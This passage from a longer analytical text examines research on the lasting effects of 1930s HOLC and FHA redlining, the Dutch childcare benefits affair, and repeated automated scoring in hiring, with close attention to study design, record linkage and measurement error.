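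A bigger problem is that these estimates are imprecise. The population rule assigned maps to whole cities, so hexagons in the same city are not independent pieces of evidence. For their main standard errors, Hynsjö and Perdoni treat the same city in 1930 and in 1940 as two separate groups. When they group the data by city alone, which they call their most conservative option, the 95 percent interval for the effect on house values in D areas runs from a fall of about 17 percent to a rise of about 3 percent. Among the D-grade effects, only the one on the Black share remains statistically significant. But during the 1920s, the Black share of these areas had already grown 0.6 percentage points faster in the cities that later got maps, a difference that is within sampling error but almost half the size of the estimated effect.

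The effects also differed greatly between red areas. Where most residents were Black, a D grade lowered house values by about 12 percent and home ownership by 3.7 percentage points. In red areas with mostly immigrant residents, Hynsjö and Perdoni found no significant effect on either.

### Did the effects fade?

For later decades, Hynsjö and Perdoni used census tracts and records of property sales. In D areas, the Black share was 6 points higher in mapped cities than in unmapped ones in 1980 and 5 points higher in 2000. By 2010 the difference was 2 points and no longer significant. Ownership in D areas as a whole did not differ significantly in any census from 1960 on. Sale prices in C and D areas were lower in mapped cities from 1965 to 1980, but the difference was no longer detectable from 1985. Hynsjö and Perdoni suggest that the lending laws of 1974 to 1977 may have canceled out the maps'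 effect on prices.

The timing fits, but the sales data are sparse in the years that matter most. They cover 11 percent of neighbourhoods in 1980, 21 percent in 1985 and 76 percent in 2005. The 1980 estimate is hard to believe, because it implies that a D grade cut prices by about 66 percent, compared with 8 percent in 1940. Some of the apparent recovery may come from other cities and neighbourhoods entering the data. The later estimates are also very imprecise. In 2005 the 95 percent interval for D areas runs from a loss of 49 percent to a gain of 42 percent, so a lasting loss of a fifth could easily have gone undetected.

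The effect on home ownership in low-income D areas clearly did not fade. Ownership there was 6.1 points lower in mapped cities in 1960 and still 5.6 points lower in 2010 (standard error 1.9). Hynsjö and Perdoni's overall conclusion that the maps have no meaningful effect on American neighbourhoods today therefore holds only for the average D area, and the price data behind it are weak.

### When a missing decision can be reconstructed

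The HOLC never graded Raleigh, but the city's 1930 census returns survive, as do hundreds of examples of how the agency graded similar streets elsewhere. Researchers could use these records to estimate the grades Raleigh's streets would have received, and could use the same approach when an organisation made a decision but lost the record. *Sorting or Siting* already uses machine-learned grades for unmapped cities to study a different outcome, people's exposure to environmental hazards.

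The approach needs surviving inputs for the missing cases, and also cases where both the inputs and the decision survive. The 1930 census describes the neighbourhoods that the FHA rated, but the approach can't reconstruct the FHA's lost maps because none of its ratings survive to train a model on.

The surviving inputs must also stand in for whatever the decision-makers knew. HOLC agents collected information from local lenders about mortgages, defaults and interest rates, none of which is in the census. The forest performed well without this information, probably because it closely followed rents, incomes and house values. Fishback and colleagues estimate that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in the lowest-rated zones. That is consistent with the grades mostly following conditions the census recorded.

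Reconstruction also assumes that agents would have graded the unmapped cities by the same rule. If they would have been more lenient in towns of 35,000 people, the random forest would grade too many of Raleigh's streets red. The control group would then include some better areas, which might have held their value anyway, and the maps would look more harmful than they were.

Most of these conditions are harder to meet for automated decisions about individuals. A lender may replace its scoring model every couple of years, so a reconstruction trained on its 2015 decisions could be wrong for 2018. A credit file may show a borrower's current balances instead of those on the day of the application. The 1930 census predates the maps, but a present-day credit file contains the consequences of earlier scores, so a reconstruction would treat part of the harm as an input. The forest got much of its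 accuracy from surrounding areas that shared the same decision, and a person has no equivalent. Errors would also be most common among borderline applicants, whose outcomes are the most useful for measuring what the decision did. If the original software and the applications both survive, researchers can avoid these errors by running the software again.

Even a perfect reconstruction shows only what treatment each place received. Hynsjö and Perdoni could estimate the maps' effect because the population rule left some cities unmapped, so they could compare mapped cities with unmapped ones.

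### Gun violence at the old boundaries

Mello and Cho (2026), in *Historical Redlining and Disparities in Neighborhood Violence*, applied both the boundary design and the population cutoff to shootings between 2014 and 2023. Their data come from the Gun Violence Archive, which uses police, media and government sources to compile shootings that injured or killed someone. The boundary sample has about 400,000 census blocks in 223 cities, all within a kilometre of a line where the grade changed.

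About 12.3 percent of blocks on the lower-graded side of a line had at least one shooting in the period. On the higher-graded side, the chance was 2.5 percentage points lower, a drop of about 20 percent. There was no such drop across lines between two areas with the same grade. When Mello and Cho fitted more flexible curves near the lines, the estimated drop shrank to between 0.9 and 1.6 points.

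No comparable record of shootings by address exists from before the maps, so the study couldn't check whether shooting rates already differed between the two sides of a line. It argues that a boundary design can still work because the differences in the 1930 census do not jump exactly at the line. It also leaves out blocks whose centres lie within 81 metres of a line, because many of them fall partly on both sides. This is a sensible precaution, but it removes the data that could best distinguish a sudden jump at the line from a steep but continuous change that predates the maps.

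In the second design, Mello and Cho used Hynsjö and Perdoni's predicted grades for 97 cities to measure how much more common shootings were in lower-graded areas, in both mapped and unmapped cities. The gap was on average 3.4 points larger in the mapped cities. This supports the boundary estimate, but the 95 percent interval, about 0.2 to 6.7, only narrowly excludes zero.

Mello and Cho then asked how much of today's inequality in exposure to shootings the grades explain. The average Black American lives in a neighbourhood with about five times as much gun violence as the average white American's. They held each city's total violence fixed and calculated how shootings and residents would be distributed if areas with different grades differed only by the boundary estimates. In the mapped areas, this accounted for 5.1 percent of the gap between poor and other residents, and 7.6 percent of the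 gap between Black and Hispanic residents and white residents. They summarise the share as about five percent. Most of the inequality is between neighbourhoods that had the same grade in the same city, so the grades can't explain it.

Holding the total fixed assumes the maps only moved violence around. Anders used the population cutoff to estimate effects on whole cities and found that mapping raised present-day crime. If Anders is right, Mello and Cho's calculation leaves out part of the harm.

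Shootings still differ at the lines partly because housing does too, even though the effects on housing have apparently faded. In Mello and Cho's data for 2010, the median home was worth about $26,000 more on the higher-graded side, and median household income was about $6,700 higher. Some of the largest gaps are at the edges of A areas, which Aaronson and colleagues left out of their boundary study.

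Averages may also hide the places where the damage lasted. Gun violence is concentrated in a small share of neighbourhoods. If a low grade pushed some poor areas into a long decline while most D areas recovered, average prices could converge while shootings stayed more common on the lower-graded side. The lasting loss of ownership in low-income D areas fits this explanation, although nobody has shown that the shootings are concentrated there.

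The less interesting possibility is that the agents foresaw the trouble here too. The comparison with unmapped cities is the main evidence against this, but it is too imprecise to rule it out.

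## Following people across decades through linked records

Every estimate so far, from house prices to shootings, describes a place. Most of the families who lived on a street when the HOLC graded it had left a generation later, so the street's average in 1980 partly reflects who had moved in. Suppose ten families on a D-graded street each earned $30,000 a year, and the grade eventually cost each of them $1,000 a year. By 1980 all ten have left, and ten families earning $35,000 live there instead. The street's average income has risen by $5,000, although every original family lost income. If the newcomers earned $20,000, the average would have fallen by $10,000, ten times what the grade cost each original family.

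Hynsjö and Perdoni find that the average D area had recovered by 2010, but the people who grew up there may or may not have recovered too. To find out, researchers have to follow those people using record linkage, which matches one person's entries in separate datasets, often decades apart.

### How a match works and how it goes wrong

Dorothy Kowalski is an invented example. The 1940 census lists her as female, aged 7, born in Ohio and living at a certain address in Cleveland with her parents, Stanley and Helen. A researcher wants to know her income in 1974. By then she files her taxes as Dorothy Novak from a different address, under a Social Security number that does not appear in the census.

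A third file, the Numident, links the two. It is a database of everyone who has ever applied for a Social Security number, and it lists each applicant's name, age, sex and place of birth, and both parents' names. The search might start with women born in Ohio between 2 April 1932 and 1 April 1933, since Dorothy was 7 on census day, 1 April 1940. It then compares names, allowing for some differences in spelling. A simple search on her married name would fail, but the Numident also gives her father's surname, which she had as a child. If two women still fit, the parents' first names may identify the right one. Otherwise the researcher has to drop Dorothy or guess.

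Dorothy's address can help identify her in a file made a year or two later, but it is of little use for that after 34 years. It is mainly useful for showing which side of a HOLC line she lived on.

A false match records a stranger's income as Dorothy's. If the strangers' incomes are unrelated to the grade of her street, the estimated effect shrinks in proportion to the share of false matches. With a true loss of $2,000 and 10 percent false matches, researchers would measure an average loss of 0.9 × $2,000 = $1,800.

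False matches can also exaggerate an effect if they are more common on one side of the line. Suppose D-side children actually earn $28,000 as adults and C-side children $30,000, and that 10 percent of the D-side matches and 5 percent of the C-side matches are false. If the wrongly matched people earn $20,000 on average, the measured incomes are $27,200 and $29,500, and the gap widens from $2,000 to $2,300. If they earn $32,000, the gap narrows to $1,700.

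Missed matches cause bias when the people who go missing differ from those who are found. Suppose each side has 100 children, who all grow up to earn either $10,000 or $30,000. The C side has 20 low earners and the D side has 30, so average earnings are $26,000 and $24,000. If researchers find every high earner but only half of the low earners, the averages become about $27,800 and $26,500, and the gap shrinks by about a third.

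A stricter matching rule produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Missed matches are easy to count, but false matches look just like true ones, so statisticians have to estimate their number indirectly. *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (2025) develops a method for this and applies it to data that include Dutch birth records.

### The children of the graded streets

*The Long-run Effects of the 1930s Redlining Maps on Children* (Aaronson, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) traces children who lived near HOLC lines in 1940. The economists from the boundary study worked on it with Martha Stinson of the US Census Bureau. They matched children to the Numident by their own and their parents' names, age, sex, birthplace and state of residence. The Census Bureau replaces each Social Security number with an anonymous code, which the team used to find the same people in tax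 returns from 1974 and 1979 and in the 2000 census.

| Stage | Children (millions) | Share of all (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Living in HOLC cities in 1940 | 8.48 | 100 |
| Matched to the Numident | 5.65 | 67 |
| Found in the 1974 or 1979 tax returns | 4.63 | 55 |
| Found in the 2000 census long form | 0.6 | 7 |

The last figure is small mainly because only one person in six received the long form, which asked about education, and because many of the children had died by 2000. Better-educated people tend to live longer, so the survivors were probably somewhat better educated than the whole group.

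To check whether the tax data were missing more children from one side of the lines, the team compared how likely children from each side were to appear in them. Children from the lower-graded side were less likely to appear, but by less than half a percentage point, and only one of the four estimates was statistically significant. In the invented example above, the difference was five points. This is reassuring about the second match, but the check covers only children who already had a code. The first match lost a third of the children, and a similar check there would be more informative. The team also does not estimate how many matches were false.

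They then used the boundary study's two methods, the weighted grid lines and the unlikely real lines, and adjusted for family characteristics such as the parents' education, age and birthplace. The boundary study had home-ownership rates for streets from before and after the map, but a child has no adult income from before the map. The first method therefore depends entirely on the grid lines to show what the gap would have been without the map.

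In place of a pre-trend check, the team ran the same regressions on children in the 1910, 1920 and 1930 censuses, using race, home ownership, rents and house values as outcomes. Two of the 16 regressions showed a significant gap, one of them only at the 10 percent level, a result that could easily happen by chance.

The table shows the estimated effect of growing up on the lower-graded side. Incomes are annual and in 2000 dollars, and each range covers the estimates from both methods.

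| Outcome | D side of D-C lines | C side of C-B lines |
|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | about −0.2 | about −0.2 |
| Wages and salaries | −$1,120 to −$2,140 | −$862 to −$2,760 |
| Adjusted gross income | −$1,440 to −$2,250 | −$2,480 to −$5,890 |

Averaged over both types of line and both methods, the loss was 2.9 percent of wages and 4.3 percent of adjusted gross income, which adds other income, such as business profits and investment gains, to wages. The estimates for schooling barely depend on the method, but the wage estimate at C-B lines is three times as large with the grid lines as without them. The size of the income loss is therefore much less certain than the size of the schooling loss.

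The effects on schooling also differed between the two types of line. With the grid-line method, children on the D side of D-C lines were 2 to 3 percentage points less likely to finish high school, to attend college and to graduate from college. At C-B lines there was no effect on finishing high school, but children on the C side were about 4.5 points less likely to attend college and 5.5 points less likely to graduate. The 5.5-point drop is large because only 26 percent of this group graduated from college.

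Lost schooling probably explains only part of the lost income. Economists estimate that a year of schooling raised young men's wages by a little over 8 percent in 1979, so losing 0.2 years would lower wages by about 1.7 percent, compared with the measured income loss of 2.9 percent. The team suggests that the rest could come from lost housing wealth, failed family businesses and the instability of losing a home. It could also come from differences between families that were not recorded in the 1940 census, in which case the maps did less harm than estimated.

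Some evidence supports the wealth explanation. At C-B lines, the loss of adjusted gross income was $7,430 for children whose parents owned their home and $3,680 for the others, although the difference is not statistically significant. The loss was also especially large among people who reported capital gains, at $10,100 for those with capital gains but no business income. That comparison is hard to interpret because having investments to sell in the 1970s may depend on where someone grew up.

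About 96 to 97 percent of the children had moved to another census tract by the 1970s, so a study of their old streets would have missed nearly all of them. They still earned less, and they tended to live in slightly worse-off neighbourhoods, mostly because fewer of their neighbours had finished high school or college. That gap was only 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations on the team's index of neighbourhood conditions.

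### Mostly white children

The vast majority of the children in the sample were white, because most children in urban neighbourhoods in 1940 were. The estimated loss of schooling was much larger for non-white children, but too imprecise for the team to conclude that it differed from the loss among white children. Under the Census Bureau's confidentiality rules, the team also had to combine all non-white groups, so there is no separate estimate for Black children.

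The boundary method adds to the problem because, as Aaronson and colleagues point out, it leaves out the interiors of red areas, where Black families may have been more concentrated. The best individual-level evidence on redlining is therefore mainly about white children who lived within a quarter of a mile of a better-graded street. It is a poor basis for estimating how much redlining harmed Black families, and multiplying 2.9 percent by the number of Black children in red areas would give a figure that nobody has measured.

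### Seventy-two years

The study was possible because several old files survived and the Census Bureau could join them. The US National Archives releases individual census returns 72 years after the census, so the names and addresses from 1940 became public in 2012. The genealogy company Ancestry and the Minnesota Population Center turned them into a database covering the whole population. The team used the restricted version inside the bureau, because the 2000 returns stay closed until 2072 and tax returns are confidential.

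The tax files from 1974 and 1979 were just as important. By 2000 most of the children had retired and the vast majority owned a home, so their incomes and home ownership were poor measures of how their careers had gone. If those files had not survived, the study would have had little to report on income.

Census records become public too late to be useful for studying most automated decisions. Individual records from the 2010 US census will open in 2082, when a child who was five in 2010 will be 77. A researcher who wants answers sooner has to work inside a statistical agency or tax authority that already holds records of later outcomes, as some American researchers do when they link court records to earnings.

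### Families harmed by the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Each resident of the Netherlands has a citizen service number, which appears in tax, benefit and care records and is a much better key for linking them than names and birthplaces. Statistics Netherlands (CBS, from its Dutch name) replaces this number with a pseudonymous code and can then follow families from one register to another.

CBS used this system to study the childcare benefits affair, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The authority used an automated risk model to select people for checks, and NL Times' *Far more children taken from homes of victims* (2022) reports that the authority's profiling often relied on race and ethnicity. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead officials to reclaim a whole year's benefit. They also denied suitable repayment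 plans to parents they judged grossly negligent or dishonest. By late 2022, CBS had counted 2,090 children of affected parents placed in care since 2015, and many people suspected the debts were the reason.

CBS's *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022) examined whether the affair had led to more child protection measures, court orders that put a family under supervision or transfer custody to a guardian. The study started with more than 25,000 parents whom the government had recognised as victims. Only about 7,500 had been through a full review that produced a date for the first wrongful correction. The child protection data ran from 2011 to 2021, and CBS wanted one year of data before the harm and three years after it, so it kept people harmed between 2012 and 2018. After dropping some who could not be compared with anyone, it had 4,100 households.

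A simple comparison with other parents would have been misleading. Only 29 percent of the victims were born in the Netherlands to two Dutch-born parents, compared with 78 percent of applicants in the 1.26 million households that received the benefit in the same years but were not recognised as victims. About half of the victims were single parents. In the year before the harm, around 3 percent of the victims' households had a child protection measure, compared with less than 1 percent of the other households.

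CBS therefore paired each victim with one similar parent from the larger group. The two had to match exactly on country of origin, number of children and year. Among the exact matches, CBS picked the parent whose propensity score, the estimated probability of becoming a victim, was closest to the victim's. The score used ten characteristics from before the recorded date of harm, including household income, age at the birth of the first child, unpaid health insurance, use of mental health care and whether anyone in the household had been a crime suspect.

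The table gives the percentage of households with at least one measure, worked out from the agency's difference-in-differences regression.

| | Year before | Three years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 2.6 | 4.0 | +1.4 |
| Matched parents | 2.7 | 4.0 | +1.3 |

The estimated effect is 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.6. Much of the rise in both groups probably comes from counting three years instead of one. CBS also found no significant effect among low-income families, single parents or families with a migration background.

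### Objections to the Dutch result

CBS first published these results under the heading that being harmed did not raise the chance of a child protection measure. The analysis stayed the same, but in January 2023 CBS changed the heading to say that it had found no evidence of an increase on average, as the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Addendum* (2023) records.

The correction matters because the 95 percent interval runs from about −1.1 to +1.3 percentage points. An increase of 1.3 points would mean about 50 extra families with a measure among the 4,100, and over 300 if the same rate applied to all 25,000 recognised victims. The interval excludes a very large average effect, but it includes increases that would be a scandal in their own right.

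The date of harm is a more serious weakness. CBS used the date of the first wrongful correction in the tax authority's system, but a family may have felt the effects only when officials began collecting the debt, perhaps years later, so three years of follow-up could miss some of the consequences. If the recorded date was instead too late, the matching would hide harm. A family that had already stopped paying for health insurance because of the affair would be paired with one that had stopped for another reason, and both might then be equally likely to end up in court.

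CBS also could not distinguish a demand for €1,500 from one for €50,000, so the average may hide any effect on the families with the largest debts. The matched group may also include victims who had not come forward by July 2022. Matching makes this more likely, because it picks the parents who most resemble known victims. Like a false match, an unrecognised victim in that group pulls the estimate towards zero.

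The list of victims also contains errors. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites reporting by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents received compensation although they were not really victims. The 2022 study is less affected because it used only fully reviewed cases, but a study that counted everyone on the compensation list as harmed would probably underestimate the effect badly. Even a perfect list would identify everyone harmed by the affair without showing whom the risk model had selected, so CBS's estimate can't separate the software's contribution from that of the officials and the strict repayment rules.

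The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, a government commission that spoke with affected families, reached a very different conclusion in *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025). It found that in almost all of these families the affair had damaged family life so much that it eventually led to a child's removal. Many had lived quietly before the tax authority's demands, or had problems they could have kept under control. These accounts are good evidence of how a debt can lead to a removal, through stress, lost work and conflict between partners. They can't show how often this happened, because the commission focused on families whose children had been removed and had no comparison group. Both findings could be true if the affair caused removals in a few hundred families, too few to stand out in the CBS data.

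According to Advocatie (2025), a Dutch legal news site, the judiciary studied its own court files but could not tell from them in what order the families' problems had arisen.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody had a complete record of removals. The Dutch courts centrally register requests to remove a child but not the judges' rulings. A temporary law that took effect in July 2023 allowed the justice ministry to match the tax authority's list of victims with data from the courts and the child protection board. The Government of the Netherlands' *Targeted support offered to victims of the childcare benefits scandal* (2023) gives the first count as 1,819 children. Staff then checked individual case files and raised the total to 3,103, so the first round of matching had missed about 40 percent of the children.

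The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen asked CBS for data to compare victims whose children had been removed with victims whose children had not. CBS refused in January 2025, and the commission's report includes the explanation in its annexes. CBS wrote that it had no reliable date for the start of the harm, although in 2022 it had used the review date as the best indication available. It also had no equally complete removal records for parents who were not victims, because the ministry's list covered only victims. Without those records, nobody can say how many of the 3,103 children would have been removed anyway.

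## When the surviving records are not those of the main actor

The Dutch records had gaps, but they came from the authority that had made the demands. The best-preserved redlining records, the HOLC maps, may not come from the agency that did the most harm. The HOLC had almost finished lending when it began mapping, whereas the FHA went on deciding which mortgages to insure for decades. By 1940 the FHA backed 13 percent of the country's outstanding mortgage debt on homes for one to four families, and by the 1950s it and the Veterans Administration together backed about half. If the FHA's own ratings did most of the damage, economists who studied the HOLC maps may have found a real effect and wrongly attributed it to the HOLC.

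### The missing FHA files

The HOLC maps went to the National Archives in 1969. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021) cites two earlier scholars who wrote that the FHA systematically destroyed its rating maps because of a 1969 lawsuit. This account is second-hand, but the files are certainly missing. The Archives hold many FHA maps of housing data, but almost none show ratings, and the agency's records of where it insured loans are also missing.

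A few FHA rating maps survived, so the Chicago Fed's statement that they no longer exist is slightly too broad. The Chicago Housing Authority redrew the one for Chicago. *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story* (Brown 2023) describes two more at the National Archives, for Racine and Kenosha in Wisconsin. Both date from 1934, before the HOLC began its city survey, and both use green, blue, yellow and red. The legend on the HOLC's 1936 map of Seattle, which an FHA official helped prepare, repeats the FHA's four labels word for word, from "best" to "hazardous".

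### Rebuilding the loans from county land records

When a lender takes a house as security, the county records the mortgage so that later buyers can check whether anyone else has a claim on the property. The FHA did not run the county offices and could not destroy their records. Fishback, Rose and their co-authors used those records to find loans that the agency's files no longer listed.

The team chose Baltimore, Peoria (Illinois) and Greensboro (North Carolina) because those counties had put images of their old land records online. Elsewhere, they would mostly have had to read microfilm in person. FHA loans were easy to recognise because they used a standard form that mentioned the National Housing Act. In Baltimore, clerks had put transactions with out-of-state parties in every tenth volume, so the team could concentrate on about 50 volumes instead of 500. In Greensboro, they had to go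 through every transaction.

The team found 11,751 HOLC loans from 1933 to 1936 and 4,334 FHA-insured loans from May 1935 to April 1940. The HOLC totals match the agency's published county figures. The FHA published only combined totals for cities and their suburbs, and the team found 96 percent of that number in Peoria, 88 percent in Greensboro and 70 percent in Baltimore, where they did not search the suburban counties. They placed each loan on the HOLC map of its city. The table compares the percentage of loans in D-graded areas with the percentage of homeowners who lived there in 1940.

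| | Homeowners | HOLC loans | FHA-insured loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 23.4 | 23.2 | 1.6 |
| Peoria | 29.8 | 19.4 | 2.2 |
| Greensboro | 18.6 | 17.1 | 1.2 |

In Baltimore, the HOLC's lending in D areas was almost exactly in line with the number of homeowners there. In five years, the FHA insured only about 57 loans in those areas, out of 3,540 in the city.

The team matched borrowers to the census by name, spouse's name and address to learn their race. They found 61 to 67 percent of the HOLC's borrowers in the 1930 census and 66 to 78 percent of the FHA's in the 1940 census. Black borrowers had 21.5 percent of the HOLC's loans in Greensboro, where Black people made up 22.9 percent of homeowners, and 1.3 percent in Peoria, where they made up 1.5 percent. In Baltimore they had 8 to 10 percent of the loans, at least twice their 4 percent share of homeowners. These shares don't prove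 that the HOLC treated applicants equally, because it lent to people who were close to losing their homes, and Black owners may have been in that position more often. The team had no data on the applicants the HOLC turned down.

The FHA's loans went to 25 Black borrowers in Baltimore, one in Greensboro and none in Peoria. If Black people had made up the same share of its matched borrowers as they did of homeowners in 1940, there would have been about 100, 23 and 5. Income probably explains part of the shortfall, since the typical FHA borrower earned more than about three-quarters of homeowners in the same city. The agency also favoured new houses, which developers almost never built for Black buyers.

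Baltimore's exceptions suggest that race mattered separately from income. Eleven of the 25 borrowers lived in Morgan Park, which a Black college had developed for its faculty and other Black residents. Its deeds barred white occupants, a stream ran along three sides, and no street connected it to the white neighbourhood next door, so the racial change that the FHA's manual warned against was very unlikely there.

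In Greensboro, Hazel, a Black schoolteacher, refinanced her house with a $2,300 HOLC loan in January 1935, on a street the agency later coloured red. She could not keep up the payments and lost the house in 1940. John, an attorney, and his wife Pattie built a house in the city in 1938 with a $6,000 FHA-insured loan, in an area with racially restrictive deeds and a B grade. When interest rates fell the next year, they refinanced from 5 percent to 4.5 percent with a second FHA-insured loan.

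### Before and after the maps

The HOLC finished its final maps of Baltimore and Greensboro in mid-1937 and its map of Peoria in October 1938. By May 1937, the FHA had insured about 1,100 loans in Baltimore, very few of them in areas the HOLC would soon grade D. Across the three cities, about 25 percent of FHA-insured loans were in C areas both before and after the maps appeared.

Baltimore also allowed a sharper test, because the HOLC's 1937 map gave many neighbourhoods a worse grade than the map it had drafted in October 1936. If FHA staff had been following the grades, their lending should have dropped in those neighbourhoods. Fishback and colleagues found that it stayed about the same.

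The FHA had its own information. By the end of 1935, federal relief workers had surveyed the housing in 152 cities block by block. In January 1935, months before the HOLC's survey began, the FHA published a 200-page analysis of all 1,167 blocks in Peoria to find out whether such data could help it rate neighbourhoods. Baltimore had no block data until 1940, but the FHA avoided the same kinds of areas there, perhaps by looking at rents. The HOLC may have learned from the FHA. The HOLC's survey reports name an FHA employee among the people consulted in only 12 cities, but in four of those the FHA supplied data or maps.

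The team concluded in 2021 that the HOLC maps had little effect on where either agency's loans went. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2022) were more cautious in their accepted manuscript, writing that the ways the maps could have affected lending were "likely quite limited". The second wording fits the evidence better, because data from three cities chosen for their online records can't rule out a modest effect elsewhere.

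### Who saw the HOLC maps?

The belief that the HOLC started federal redlining comes largely from Kenneth Jackson, who found the maps. *Governing*, a magazine about state and local government, quotes Jackson's 1985 claim that the agency "initiated the practice" and notes that later books, including Richard Rothstein's *The Color of Law*, gave the maps a similarly large role. These accounts can be right only if lenders or the FHA used the maps.

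The FHA received three or four copies of the HOLC maps sometime between 1937 and 1940. Its staff probably used them to check their own ratings and to fill in cities without block data. By 1942 the FHA had block data for 345 cities, and the HOLC maps were going out of date. That leaves about five years in which the maps could have made much difference to the FHA.

There is little evidence about whether private lenders saw the HOLC's maps, and historians read the same documents in opposite ways. The National Archives' guide to the maps states that no private interest ever received one. A Chicago real estate official wrote to the head of the survey that he hoped to "borrow" a map when the head wasn't looking. The historian Amy Hillier takes the letter as a sign that the HOLC kept the maps from outsiders, while Aaronson and colleagues take it as a sign that some outsiders saw them. Many lenders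 also helped make the maps. Of the 14 people who reviewed the Cleveland map, eight worked for local lenders or appraisers. Brown cites a 1938 magazine article that told readers with "a good reason" that they could see their town's map in Washington, which is hard to reconcile with strict secrecy.

Lenders could also have learned the method without seeing the maps. The HOLC's parent agency taught lenders to make their own, and wrote in August 1936 that several hundred institutions had started doing so. A large Los Angeles bank drew a map with four stages, from "Growth" to "Decadence". If lenders mostly worked this way, the federal government did spread redlining, but a bank's lines may have followed different streets from the HOLC's.

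Lenders had much easier access to the FHA's judgements than to HOLC's. In 1937 the FHA invited them to its offices to consult maps that gave the percentage of non-white residents on each block. Any lender who wanted FHA insurance had to know which areas qualified. In January 1937, before HOLC had finished its final map of Baltimore, one lender there wrote that an FHA-insured mortgage on a block "gives us a gauge by which to judge mortgage loans on other properties". This is the best direct evidence that either agency's ratings changed private lending.

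### How the boundary researchers reply

The two teams know each other's data well. Aaronson and two co-authors work at the Chicago Fed, as does Jonathan Rose, who collected Baltimore mortgage records that both teams have used.

Aaronson and colleagues' main reply, in their study of children, is that their boundary estimates can stand for federal redlining as a whole, including the FHA's part wherever its lines matched the HOLC's. Where the lines differed, comparing across HOLC lines would miss some of the FHA's effect, so the estimates may be too small. This is reasonable, but it changes the finding from an effect of the HOLC maps to a minimum effect of federal redlining, and perhaps of private redlining too.

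They also point out that the FHA's lending in D areas fell from very little to almost nothing after 1937, when it may have received the maps. In a 2019 version of their boundary study, Aaronson and colleagues count 18 such loans in Baltimore in 1937 and none in 1940. The loan search ended in spring 1940, so the zero probably covers only a few months. Even if the maps caused the entire drop, Baltimore's D areas lost about 18 insured loans a year. They would have received about 165 a year if FHA loans had been distributed in proportion to homeowners, so most of the shortfall existed before the maps.

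The same 2019 version has more promising evidence on private lending. In a 1 percent sample of Baltimore's blocks, new mortgages of all kinds followed similar trends in B, C and D areas until 1937. Lending then rose noticeably in B areas and stayed roughly flat in C and D areas, a pattern that continued until 1950 except during the war. Lenders could have produced this pattern by starting to follow the map. But in early 1938 Congress also allowed the FHA to insure longer loans on new houses, which could have raised lending more in better-graded areas because they had more land to build on. Data from one city can't separate the two explanations.

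Aaronson and colleagues calculate that about 82 percent of Chicago's residents lived in areas with the same grade on the HOLC map and the surviving FHA map. This supports using HOLC lines as a rough guide to the FHA's, at least in Chicago, but it can't show who influenced whom, because the agencies may have reached similar conclusions independently. The boundary method also depends on the exact position of the lines. If the FHA's red area extended three blocks past the HOLC's, the two maps would still agree on most of the district, but both sides of the HOLC line would have the same FHA grade.

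The population cutoff is the strongest reply because it applied only to the HOLC's maps. The FHA worked in cities above and below the cutoff, and Hynsjö and Perdoni know of no change in its practices or data at that population. A difference between mapped and unmapped cities should therefore reflect the HOLC's maps, whoever used them.

In 1942 the Census Bureau published block data for cities of more than 50,000 people. Hynsjö and Perdoni's mapped cities go up to 60,000, so from then on the FHA may have known more about some of them than about the unmapped ones. This can't affect the 1940 estimates, and the results changed little when Hynsjö and Perdoni used only the smaller mapped cities.

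The cutoff evidence therefore suggests that the HOLC maps did some harm of their own, although the estimates are imprecise. This evidence comes from small cities, and Hynsjö and Perdoni accept that the FHA findings are a reason for caution about larger cities. Both teams could be right if the maps mattered most where lenders and the FHA had little other information.

### A real effect with the wrong cause

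Suppose that a line on the HOLC map lowers home ownership on its worse side by *a* percentage points, and a line on the FHA map lowers it by *b*. If the FHA also drew a line at a share *p* of the HOLC's boundaries, and the effects simply add up, a study of HOLC boundaries will estimate:

estimated effect = a + p × b

Now suppose that the HOLC maps had no effect, that the FHA's lines caused a 10-point loss, and that the two sets of lines coincide 60 percent of the time. The estimate is 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The loss is real, but a researcher who attributes it to the HOLC has the wrong cause, and one who attributes it to the FHA understates the harm by 4 points. More data would only make the estimate more precise. Comparing the years before and after the HOLC map wouldn't help much either, because both agencies started rating neighbourhoods within a few years of each other.

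Researchers can separate *a* from *b* by comparing places where only one agency drew a line, as the Chicago map would allow, or by finding a rule that applied to only one agency, such as the population cutoff. But they need some record of what the other agency did to suspect the problem in the first place. The land records were useful here because county clerks kept them for an unrelated reason, named the programme on each loan, and had no stake in the FHA's reputation.

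Land records still have a serious gap because they contain only the loans that lenders made. In 1938 an official of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, complained that New York lenders were turning borrowers away because they expected the FHA to refuse insurance. Those refusals would not appear in the FHA's files or the county's. The records also can't show how many excluded families borrowed elsewhere. Savings and loan associations, which mostly avoided the FHA system, kept lending in neighbourhoods that the FHA would not insure, often with larger down payments or shorter terms.

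The same mistake could easily happen with software. Suppose an insurer's program decides which of a bank's loans go ahead. The bank keeps its credit scores for thirty years, but the insurer deletes its records. A researcher using the bank's archive would find that people with low scores ended up poorer, and might blame the scores. If regulators then banned the scores, the insurer's program would go on turning down the same people.

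## How repeated automated scores add up without a visible boundary

Researchers could use a HOLC line to choose which neighbours to compare. They can't do this with automated scores, because each score is assigned to a person rather than an area, and people who scored slightly higher could live anywhere.

A single vendor may build hundreds of models in a few years. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that pymetrics, whose software rated job applicants on how they played online games, used 555 models for 1,746 positions between the end of 2018 and the end of 2022. Rejected applicants may not know which company supplied the score, or that there was one. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) analyses 15 American legal actions and lists barriers to information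 among the five problems where investigators most need researchers' help.

One vendor can serve much of a market, because few organisations can afford to build their own system. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies use the same service to screen job applicants. Some of the best evidence on repeated decisions comes from hiring, where pymetrics gave researchers access to its records.

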